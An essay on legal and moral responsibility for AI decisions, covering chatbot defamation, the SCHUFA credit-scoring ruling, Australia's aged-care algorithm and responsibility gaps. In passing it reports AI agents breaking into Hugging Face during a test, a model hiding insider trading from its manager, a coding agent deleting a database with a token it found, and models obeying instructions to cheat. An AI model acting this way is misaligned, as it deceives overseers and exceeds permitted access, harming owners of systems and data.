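An American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the newspaper knew its story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Suppose a chatbot tells its users that a senator took a bribe. Nobody at the company knew about the statement, so the senator cannot prove what anyone there thought of it. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot like a badly designed product. The senator's lawyers would instead ask how often it had invented crimes in testing, what could have reduced the errors, and what the company did about earlier complaints. If the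 company had taken reasonable steps, it could win even though the statement was false.

Ayres and Balkin answer the concern about free speech by arguing that the malice rule protects people who debate public affairs, whereas a program has no liberty to lose and cannot be frightened into silence. They are right about the program, but the company that runs it may still be deterred. If damages were high enough, the company might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians at all, and users would lose accurate answers along with false ones.

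Under this approach, the question in the Hugging Face case would be whether a careful laboratory would have run the test that way, rather than who meant to break in. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* stresses that OpenAI chose the test's conditions and "intentionally" left off safeguards. Those choices are the evidence a claimant would need in a negligence case, though they do not prove intentional access. The warnings in May and June would also matter more, since a claimant would only have to show that reasonable staff would have acted on them. The claimant's main difficulty would be that laboratories had little shared practice for testing agents this capable, so experts could disagree about what a careful laboratory would have done.

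Parts of existing law already work like this. Ohm told senators that state negligence and product liability claims could hold AI companies accountable, as could laws against unfair or deceptive practices. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident. But MLex (2026) reports that some observers doubt whether consumer protection law fits an internal test of a model that was not on sale.

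Strict liability would be simpler, because OpenAI would have to pay even if its precautions had been excellent. Ohm urged Congress to consider it for cases where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face incident might fall outside that proposal, since nobody was hurt and it is debatable whether a platform for sharing models is critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley described a broader principle at the hearing: "if you break it, you pay for it."

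### Offences based on precautions

Legislators can make a company criminally liable without requiring proof that the company or its software intended a crime. One example is the British offence of failure to prevent fraud, which Parliament created in 2023 and which came into force in September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any director knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was unreasonable to expect any.

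Suppose an energy company's salesman lies to customers about their bills to win contracts. Once the prosecutor proves the salesman's fraud, the company has to show how it trained and checked its sales staff. The court would hear more about the company's audits than about what its directors knew or intended.

This offence would not cover the Hugging Face incident, because hacking is not on its list of frauds and a person must still have committed the underlying crime. An AI agent is not a person in law, so replacing the salesman with a chatbot could take the case outside the offence. The model is useful for AI only if legislators also drop the requirement for a guilty individual. For example, they could make it an offence for a company to let its system enter someone else's computer without permission, unless the company had taken reasonable precautions.

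The bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy comes close to this. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Knowledge would be easy to prove against OpenAI, which was running a test to measure that ability, so the case would depend on the safeguards. OpenAI could point to its attempts to isolate the agents, its monitoring and its repairs in July, while prosecutors could point to the weakened safeguards and the alert that did not stop the test.

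Such an offence would describe what OpenAI may have done wrong more accurately than a charge of hacking would. It could also be harsh, because someone who merely "should have known" has been careless, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. American criminal law has sometimes punished people who ignored danger without wanting harm. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* recounts the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents of being out of control or threatening people and other dogs. But Knoller knew about their behaviour. The same article describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire killed three people in a Pinto. The jury acquitted the company, even though prosecutors said that executives had known of the design flaw.

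Companies may also respond by producing paperwork. Cohen and colleagues advise them to document every decision about safeguards before they make it, and say that a recorded risk analysis can be an effective defence against an accusation of recklessness. Good records would have helped OpenAI if the people who ran the July response had learned of the May warning from them. But if the company had written a careful analysis and then run the same test, the records would not have helped Hugging Face. A court would therefore have to judge whether the precautions were any good, which requires technical knowledge that few judges or jurors have.

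### Wrongs that depend on a state of mind

The intent requirement can be dropped with little loss where the law's main purpose is to prevent or repair damage. Hugging Face pays the same to fix a broken server whatever anyone knew or intended. But even in hacking law, the requirement protects people who get into a system by accident. Many security specialists thought the American hacking statute was too broad even before AI agents tested its limits. A legislature could remove the requirement just for companies that run AI agents, but Bailey points out that hacking statutes are supposed to be neutral between technologies.

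Dropping the requirement to show knowledge would change fraud more, because fraud depends on what the speaker knew. A court that ignored the difference between a mistake and a lie would punish inaccuracy as fraud. The law already allows claims for careless misstatements, such as Moffatt's against Air Canada. Through such a claim, a court can compensate the customer without finding the company dishonest or deciding what a chatbot believed.

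In an insider trading case, the important question is whether the trader used confidential information. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had a model trade shares for a simulated firm. The model received a tip about a merger, bought the shares, and hid the reason in its report to its manager. If a court asked only whether the trade was profitable and came before the announcement, it would also condemn a program that bought the same shares because of a public price trend. But the court would not need to settle what the model intended. An expert could run the model many times with and without the tip to see whether the tip made it more likely to buy. If it did, that would show that the model used the information, though not that anyone at the firm wanted it to.

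Intentional discrimination would also lose its distinctive point under a rule based only on results. A court would ask whether the online lender refuses more applicants from one ethnic group and whether it has a good business reason for its criteria. That is a sensible rule for getting lenders to fix their models, and American law already uses something like it in employment and housing. But it treats a lender that overlooked a harmful pattern the same as one that wanted to keep a group out. If the model uses ethnicity directly, an expert can change the ethnicity on an application and see whether a refusal becomes an approval. If it uses postcodes instead, that change may have no effect, and the court would still have to ask why somebody at the lender put postcodes into the data.

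## When a recommendation followed by a person is already the decision

In many organisations, software produces a score, a ranking or a draft, and a member of staff approves or changes it. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* defines the practice to include recommending a decision to a person as well as making one. Suppose the online lender buys its estimates from an outside agency, and an employee called Priya looks at each estimate and clicks "approve" or "refuse". Formally, Priya decides every application. But if she refuses everyone whose score is below the cut-off, an applicant might reasonably say that the score had already determined the outcome.

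### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered an arrangement like this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks and other businesses predictions of whether consumers will pay their debts. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they have.

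A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to reveal the factors it used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the law.

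Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a statute with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. People subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

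SCHUFA's score therefore fell under Article 22 only if it was a decision, was solely automated, and significantly affected OQ. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges thought the word broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for its effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that the bank almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

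The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have no way to get an explanation of her score. She could not have demanded one from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The bank would have owed her an explanation, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. A bank could also have pointed to an employee like Priya and argued that its own decision was not solely automated.

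The court's reasoning in the SCHUFA case is close to Lord Hoffmann's method in *Meridian*, since it chose the reading that would serve the statute's purpose. The judges did not say that SCHUFA's software weighed reasons or that the bank had decided nothing. One loan application can involve two decisions by two companies, and the applicant may need something different from each.

### A decision that depends on the customer

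Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary website, points out that the ruling oddly makes the score a decision because of a factual finding about how banks respond to it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another investigates further and refuses only 40. Even if SCHUFA made the same calculation for both, it would probably have made a decision about the first bank's applicants but not the second's. It may not know how either bank uses its scores. An agency that wanted to avoid Article 22 could tell its customers to treat the score as one factor among several, so a court would need evidence of how they actually used it.

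The ruling also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA's business was lawful. A German statute regulated the use of credit scores, but the court doubted that this was enough to authorise producing them.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the material to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

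The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, says the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states seem less keen. A draft compromise between them no longer contained the proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A looser rule would change when companies may automate a decision, but courts would still have to determine whether the decision was the score, the person's click or both.

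### How often people depart from the advice

Banks have strong commercial reasons to follow scores. Public officials may have more freedom to depart from them, but they do not always use it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) examines a computerised questionnaire that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help a job centre could offer them. Staff could change the category, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

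That figure is consistent both with staff who never really looked and with staff who looked carefully and found the categories nearly always right. Telling the two apart requires cases in which the software was known to be wrong.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a call. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. The researchers worked out what each score should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff did not know about the fault, so they must have been relying on something besides the score.

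Overriding an algorithm more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of those overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better. A court could not have told the two groups apart by looking only at how often each judge overrode the algorithm.

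All three studies concern people who had the authority to disagree. In Australia, a government gave officials the title of decision-maker without that authority.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Since November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much help older Australians can get at home. An assessor interviews the person for up to three hours and enters the answers. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of support, using rules set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025. Whether the algorithm counts as AI matters little to someone who gets the wrong level of support, but the health department insists that it doesn't and calls it a "classification algorithm", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*.

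By law, an official called an assessment delegate decides the level. But in internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, assessors were told not to use the override function to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. They could depart from the result only for purposes such as recommending short-term or residential care.

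The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked officials at a Senate hearing what the delegates were for. "They're basically handed information, and they can't change it, but they're the decision maker," he said. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that the delegate checked that staff had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represented the person. Assessors could also type comments, which helped them write a support plan but didn't affect the level.

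Suppose an assessor records that a widow can wash and dress herself, and the algorithm puts her on level 3. On Atkinson's account, the assessor has decided what the widow can do, but nobody involved in the assessment has decided that level 3 is enough for her. The level follows from rules that the government adopted, so it makes more sense to attribute it to the government than to the delegate whose name is on it. The CJEU's reasoning would support the same conclusion, since a result that no one may alter is even more decisive than a score that banks almost always follow.

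The department later let assessors reopen and amend an assessment. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes this change as a way around the ban on overrides. It helps if the assessor ticked the wrong box about washing, but not if every answer is correct and the level is still too low. The assessor might then be tempted to enter a false answer to get the right result, which would make the file wrong about the widow's health.

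Greg Pugh, another department official, explained the government's reason for removing discretion. He told the hearing that under the old system people with similar needs got very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Between 20% and 25% of home care packages in 2024–25 were approved at level four, but in some jurisdictions up to 60% were. An opponent of restoring the override, quoted in Aged Care Insite, says an "unfettered discretion" would risk undermining fairness and slowing access. The American bail study gives this argument some support, because people who override an algorithm can easily make things worse.

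But consistency is an advantage only if the algorithm is reasonably accurate. If the questions miss something about the widow's condition, the algorithm will consistently give too little to everyone like her. The department had limited evidence of the algorithm's accuracy. It had commissioned a firm called Taylor Fry to review data from a trial with 22,002 assessments. The review, which is among the released papers, was mainly about whether the data could support a system that ran alongside human funding decisions. Taylor Fry did not examine whether the system would work well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker".

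The complaints do not show how accurate the tool is. The Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Of roughly 800 requests officials described at the hearing, the department had finished 181 and changed the result in 24 of those, or about 13%. People who ask for a review are more likely to have a wrong result, so the error rate among all assessments could be much lower. It could also be higher if some people were too ill or discouraged to complain, or if the reviewers checked only whether staff had entered the answers correctly.

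The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests, but did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The Senate had already passed a bill to restore the override, but the lower house had not. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that a Senate committee called for immediate legislation in late November.

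The government prefers a narrower change. From January 2027, it expects to let exceptional cases go to an official called the System Governor, who could change the result. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, objects in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* that this covers only "clearly incorrect" results. The delegate could also not raise the widow's level herself, only ask someone else to reconsider it. In cases that did not seem exceptional, the algorithm's result would still be final.

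Another Australian bill would allow computer systems in the national disability insurance scheme to make "evaluative determinations" without any person reaching a conclusion. iTnews says these include cases where "a state of mind" is formed. In *Pintarich*, the tax office's letter was not a decision because no officer had reached a conclusion. A clause like this could make a computer's output count as a decision without the agency pretending that an official had considered the case.

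### Two reviewers and a thousand files

Priya's click is her own decision about a loan only if she could really have clicked the other button. She needs practical authority to depart from the score. If doing so requires a manager's signature and counts against her in her annual review, she has less authority than her job description suggests. She also needs information beyond the score, such as the application itself and any letter about a stay in hospital, and time to read it. If she has to clear 1,000 files in an eight-hour day, she has less than 29 seconds for each.

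A record of sometimes disagreeing is useful evidence that these conditions are met. Suppose Priya changes 1 recommendation in 1,000, while her colleague Tom changes 150. This difference alone doesn't show that Tom decides and Priya rubber-stamps, because that depends on how often the score leads to the wrong answer. If it does so in 2 cases out of 1,000, Priya may have found half of the mistakes, and Tom has made at least 148 unnecessary changes. If it does so in 200, Priya has missed at least 199 mistakes, and Tom may have done well.

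Tom's 150 changes show that he had some authority, which the aged-care delegates lacked, but not that he used it sensibly. He might have approved applicants who had a good explanation for their missed payments, or people whose surnames sounded familiar. The lender should therefore record why he changed each recommendation, not only that he did. Setting reviewers a target for disagreement would be a mistake, because they could meet it by changing cases at random.

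The lender can test Priya by doing deliberately what happened by accident in Allegheny County. It could add to her queue 20 test files whose scores rest on an obvious error, such as an income with a missing zero. If she catches 18, she probably makes few changes because the scores are good, not because she isn't paying attention. If she catches none, she isn't reviewing the files, whatever her contract says. The test would not show how well she judges less obvious matters, such as whether an illness explains a missed payment.

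Suppose Priya passes. She has the authority, the files and enough time, she catches the planted errors, and she still agrees with the agency 999 times in 1,000. The refusals are then fully her decisions, and the law can attribute them to the lender without any theory about software. But the agency's score may still be a decision under the SCHUFA ruling, because the CJEU asked how strongly the lender relies on the score, and even careful reliance can be strong. That test makes sense if the purpose is to get the applicant an explanation, because she needs to know how the agency calculated her score however careful Priya was. If the purpose is to blame someone for a bad refusal, Priya's care matters a great deal. If her employer had given her only 29 seconds per file, it would have a weak case for blaming her.

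## Whether saying that the AI decided lets people off

If Priya has 29 seconds for each file, she can fairly say that the agency's software settled most of the refusals. Her employer may want to say the same, and so may the agency, whose engineers never chose to refuse anybody. Some philosophers think they can all be right, which would leave nobody to blame for the harm. They call this a responsibility gap. Others reply that somebody is nearly always to blame, and that talk of machine decisions only gives that person an excuse. Experiments can test how people behave when a machine comes between them and the result, though they cannot settle who deserves blame.

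### The argument for a responsibility gap

The best-known version of the argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns from experience changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators can neither fully control nor predict what it does.
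3. Therefore, nobody is to blame for some of the harm that such machines cause.

The conclusion also assumes that the machine itself is not to blame, which List might dispute for some future systems.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer hands control of a machine to the operator by providing a manual that describes how the machine will behave. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, she is not at fault and society bears the loss.

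Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases common. He imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the delay doesn't show that the lift was defective. Matthias adds that people will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

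He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes his conclusion look broader than it is. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on driverless cars that separates a culpability gap (nobody to blame) from an accountability gap (nobody to explain the harm in public) and a compensation gap (nobody to pay). Control and foresight matter more for blame than for explanation or payment. Even if nobody deserves blame for the missed meeting, the lift's manufacturer can explain how the lift learns and pay compensation.

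### Blame for taking the risk

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly warning of its dangers. He regards that as a different point, but his critics build their main reply on it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, compares people who deploy AI to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but she knew she might have a seizure and chose to drive anyway. The chapter concludes that people can be responsible for a harm they could no longer control when it happened. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon cannot predict which civilian it will kill, but knows that it may kill civilians.

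Matthias considers statistical knowledge of this kind useless for assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out an error in one of them. But people are often to blame for risks they know only statistically. For example, a driver who knows her tyres are worn can be to blame for skidding, even if she could not have predicted at which bend it would happen.

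The reply is weaker where the risk was worth taking. Suppose driverless cars have half as many accidents as human drivers, and a passenger chooses one for that reason. She knows it might hit a cyclist, but it would be strange to blame her for picking the safer option. The chapter also accepts that there may be a gap if nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences. So the reply makes the gap smaller but doesn't close it. It covers PocketOS fairly well, since anyone who lets a coding agent near live systems can foresee that it might delete something. It covers the online lender even better, because the lender could have tested its model on thousands of old applications before using it on new ones.

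### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another reply is that someone can agree beforehand to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high military or political standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever military robots do. Volvo has made a narrower promise to accept liability for its self-driving cars, according to Lima and Cha (2020) in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*.

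Such a promise, like the hospital's acceptance of liability for its dosing software, can close a compensation gap but cannot make a careful person blameworthy. It may still be useful because it gives a commander a strong reason to be careful.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, avoids this difficulty by looking for someone who must answer for the harm instead of someone to blame. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to call this bad luck and leave. The child's parents can demand that he explain what happened, show that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if he caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if he met that obligation.

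If software were driving the lorry, the engineers who wrote it, the team that tested it, the designers of its warning display and the person using it might all meet this condition. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. His account explains why "the AI decided" is a poor answer to grieving parents even when nobody was careless. In practice, though, the parents may get little from it, because each of twenty people can truthfully say that she did her best and that others did most of the work. The parents would learn more if one company had to collect the answers and explain how they fit together.

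### Gaps that may be acceptable

Danaher argues that some gaps in responsibility are welcome. He describes a doctor who can save only one of two patients, an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Whichever she chooses, she fails somebody she had a duty to help, and she may carry the guilt for years. She could persuade herself that the choice was easy, live with the guilt, or ask a colleague to choose, which only passes the burden on. If a machine chooses, nobody has to carry that burden. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes an advantage, and he accepts that some systems make the burden heavier.

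Saying that the AI decided works best when both options are defensible and the doctor would otherwise suffer for a choice that no one could have made well. It is less convincing if the AI follows a rule that the hospital wrote, because the hospital then made the hard choice earlier and for many patients at once. A family might reasonably want to know why the hospital preferred younger patients.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also doubts that a gap would be a disaster. People assign blame partly to prevent further harm, but a programmer may be able to repair a hiring algorithm without anyone being punished. People also assign blame to show respect for victims, and a funeral can do that too. But someone has to be willing to pay for the repair, and a company has less reason to pay if it can avoid both blame and damages by pointing to its software. The harm from a gap therefore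 depends largely on whether people do behave worse when they can avoid both.

### Dishonesty when people delegate to AI

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In one, 597 participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the results themselves, and others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. In a repeat with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were much the same.

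| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Enter each result | About 95% |
| Machine with rules | Specify what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of examples, from honest to dishonest | About 50% |
| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | About 15% |

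The researchers suggest that people find it morally harder to lie when they have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has done so, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to get it and avoid admitting to herself that she told it to cheat. This explanation fits the last two rows but not the second, where participants had to give explicit instructions and still cheated more than those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected that. Handing over the task may itself make lying easier. The dial may also have encouraged cheating by drawing attention to profit.

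In another experiment comparing AI agents with human ones, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language and 975 others act as human agents with a financial incentive to follow them. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But when the instruction was to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, while many human agents reported honestly instead.

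The pattern was similar when participants had to declare earnings subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents 85%, a small but statistically significant difference. Machines carried out about 60% of the instructions to evade the tax entirely. Across both tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's message reduced the machines' compliance most. All four models are now old, so current ones may comply more or less often.

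These results concern individuals playing for small sums, not companies. The experiments varied how people gave instructions, not whether anyone later said that the machine had decided. They do suggest that being able to set vague goals tempts people to cheat. A manager who tells the parasol agent to maximise profit is in much the same position as a participant turning the dial, though a compliance department may oversee her. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

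### Whom people blame

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment. Participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own work or an agent's would determine another player's pay. For some participants the agent was another person, and for others it was an algorithm whose accuracy the researchers had matched to that of the people in the room. The affected player could then raise or cut the delegator's pay. Whether the agent was a person or an algorithm made no difference when it did well. When it did badly, players were significantly more lenient toward delegators who had used an algorithm than toward those who had used a person.

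The delegators did not delegate to the algorithm significantly more often, which suggests that they did not anticipate this. But people who learned about the pattern could exploit it.

Studies of companies have found a similar effect for discrimination. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of sexist hiring. In the first, 240 Americans read about either a personnel specialist or an algorithm that discriminated against women when rating applications. Participants in other studies included British people and workers at Norwegian technology firms. Across the studies, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. They attributed less prejudice to the algorithm, which the researchers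 think explains the difference. They also gave the company less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

People sometimes still blame the humans behind a machine. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), discrimination led participants to blame an AI system's developer and user more, but not the system itself. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, cites an experiment on service companies that found the opposite of Bigman's result. When a robot's mistake cost customers money, participants held the robot less responsible than a human employee, but held the company more responsible.

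This may be because people often think of discrimination as prejudice. If they see no prejudice in the software, they may conclude that nobody has done anything very bad. But a botched order is bad whatever anyone's motive, so people look for whoever should have prevented it. If so, the lender's applicants have reason to worry, because a juror who sees no prejudice in a model may not ask who chose its training data.

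*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found in three studies that people who see human-like mental qualities in AI are more likely to blame it for moral wrongs. Joo warns against using AI as a scapegoat. But people can blame an AI system more without blaming the company less, just as they can blame both a dishonest salesman and his employer.

### Human operators as moral crumple zones

The researcher Madeleine Elish is concerned about people who get too much blame. She calls them "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In Feier and colleagues' summary, people who work with automated systems may have to take the blame even for accidents outside their control. A company can benefit from this without mentioning its software if everyone focuses on the operator.

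Lima and Cha describe responsibility as divided in the case of the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety operator in the car was the main person to blame, while Uber took on the duty to compensate. A safety operator has to watch a machine that drives well for hours and then correct it within seconds. If she was not watching, she did something wrong, but the company had designed a job in which people are likely to stop watching.

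Elish's concern seems to conflict with the finding that delegators get off lightly. Feier and colleagues also cite research in which people who monitored AI got less blame for moral wrongs than people who worked without it. The difference may depend on what the person was supposed to do. Feier's delegators had handed over the task and could not correct the result afterward. A safety operator is supposed to step in, so when the machine fails, observers can point to something she did not do. Priya is in the operator's position. Her employer can say that it had a human check every application, and that the human missed the mistake.

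### What California's statute prohibits

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, passed as AB 316, has barred one version of the excuse that the AI decided. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that there were no examples of defendants using the excuse successfully. It cited Air Canada's failed attempt to deny responsibility for its chatbot, which cost the airline C$812.02 in damages and fees.

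Subdivision (a) defines AI as a machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence its surroundings. The lender's model and the agent at PocketOS would qualify. The tax office's letter template in *Pintarich* probably would not, because it filled in a form without inferring anything.

Under subdivision (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban applies only to defendants, so a plaintiff may still say that the AI acted on its own, for instance to show that nobody was supervising it. The ban also concerns civil claims, so it would not affect a prosecution for hacking.

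Subdivision (c) preserves other defences. Technology and business groups had objected that the bill might keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the final text expressly allows all three. Suppose a car rental firm sued PocketOS in California over bookings it lost when the agent deleted the database. PocketOS could argue:

- **Causation:** an earlier fault had already wiped out the bookings.
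- **Foreseeability:** no reasonable company would have expected the agent to find an access token in an unrelated file and use it.
- **Others' fault:** the cloud provider should have required someone to confirm the deletion, and should bear part of the loss.

The argument about foreseeability comes close to what subdivision (b) prohibits, because it requires PocketOS to tell the court that the agent did something nobody asked for. PocketOS may use that fact to show that it could not have anticipated the loss, but not to show that the agent caused the loss and PocketOS therefore did not. A judge would have to distinguish these two uses of the same evidence, and jurors may find that difficult.

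Part of Matthias's argument therefore still holds. A defendant can no longer argue that it is not liable simply because the machine acted autonomously, but it can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, and a negligence claim may fail for that reason. The section does not make the plaintiff's case easier to prove, as one of the bill's supporters acknowledged. If PocketOS had taken every reasonable precaution and the loss had been unforeseeable, the rental firm might recover nothing.

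The section is compatible with the claim that AI systems make decisions. A court can apply the section without asking whether the agent had goals or weighed reasons, and the definition allows for different levels of autonomy. Ferguson, who resists saying that AI systems decide, and List, who accepts it for some systems, could both support the rule.

The words "any other person or entity" in subdivision (c) could later help defendants shift fault away from themselves. An AI system is not a legal person, so a defendant cannot easily assign it a share of the fault. But if Delaware allowed AI agents to run companies, a defendant might name one of those companies as another entity at fault, even if it had no money to pay.

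### When attribution displaces responsibility

In cases involving companies, attributing an act to one party has sometimes cleared the other and sometimes not. In *New York Central*, attributing the rebate to the railroad did not clear the assistant traffic manager. In *Tesco*, attributing the mistake to the shop manager cleared the company, because the statute protected a defendant who had taken care if the fault was "another person's". The results differed because the legal rules differed, not because the shop manager had made more of a decision than the traffic manager.

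Saying that an AI system decided shifts responsibility away from the people involved if a court or the public treats the system as another person who made the choice. The risk is greatest when the wrong depends on motive and those people gave the system only a general goal, because there may be no incriminating instruction to find. California's section bars this defense in civil cases, but a customer may still lose interest in who is responsible once she hears that an algorithm refused her.

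Saying that the AI decided can help explain an outcome without letting people off, as long as people go on to ask what humans did before the system acted. Suppose a lender's complaints team finds that its model refused an applicant because of her postcode. "The model decided" then usefully describes how the refusal came about, but the team still has to find out who put postcodes into the data, whether anyone tested the effect on different ethnic groups, and who could have stopped the refusal.

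Sometimes the people behind an AI system are not at fault for the harm it causes. They then do not deserve blame, whether one says that the system decided or malfunctioned. They may still owe the victim an explanation and, if the law imposes liability without fault, compensation.

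## How attribution divides responsibility among developers, deployers and users

Someone harmed by an AI system may need to know which of several companies should pay. The developer builds the model or the product around it, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a particular task. One company can be all three, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The online lender is in much the same position if it trained its own model, so a refused applicant can complain to the lender regardless of who she thinks made the decision. When different companies fill these roles, the theories can lead to different defendants.

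### Where each position leads

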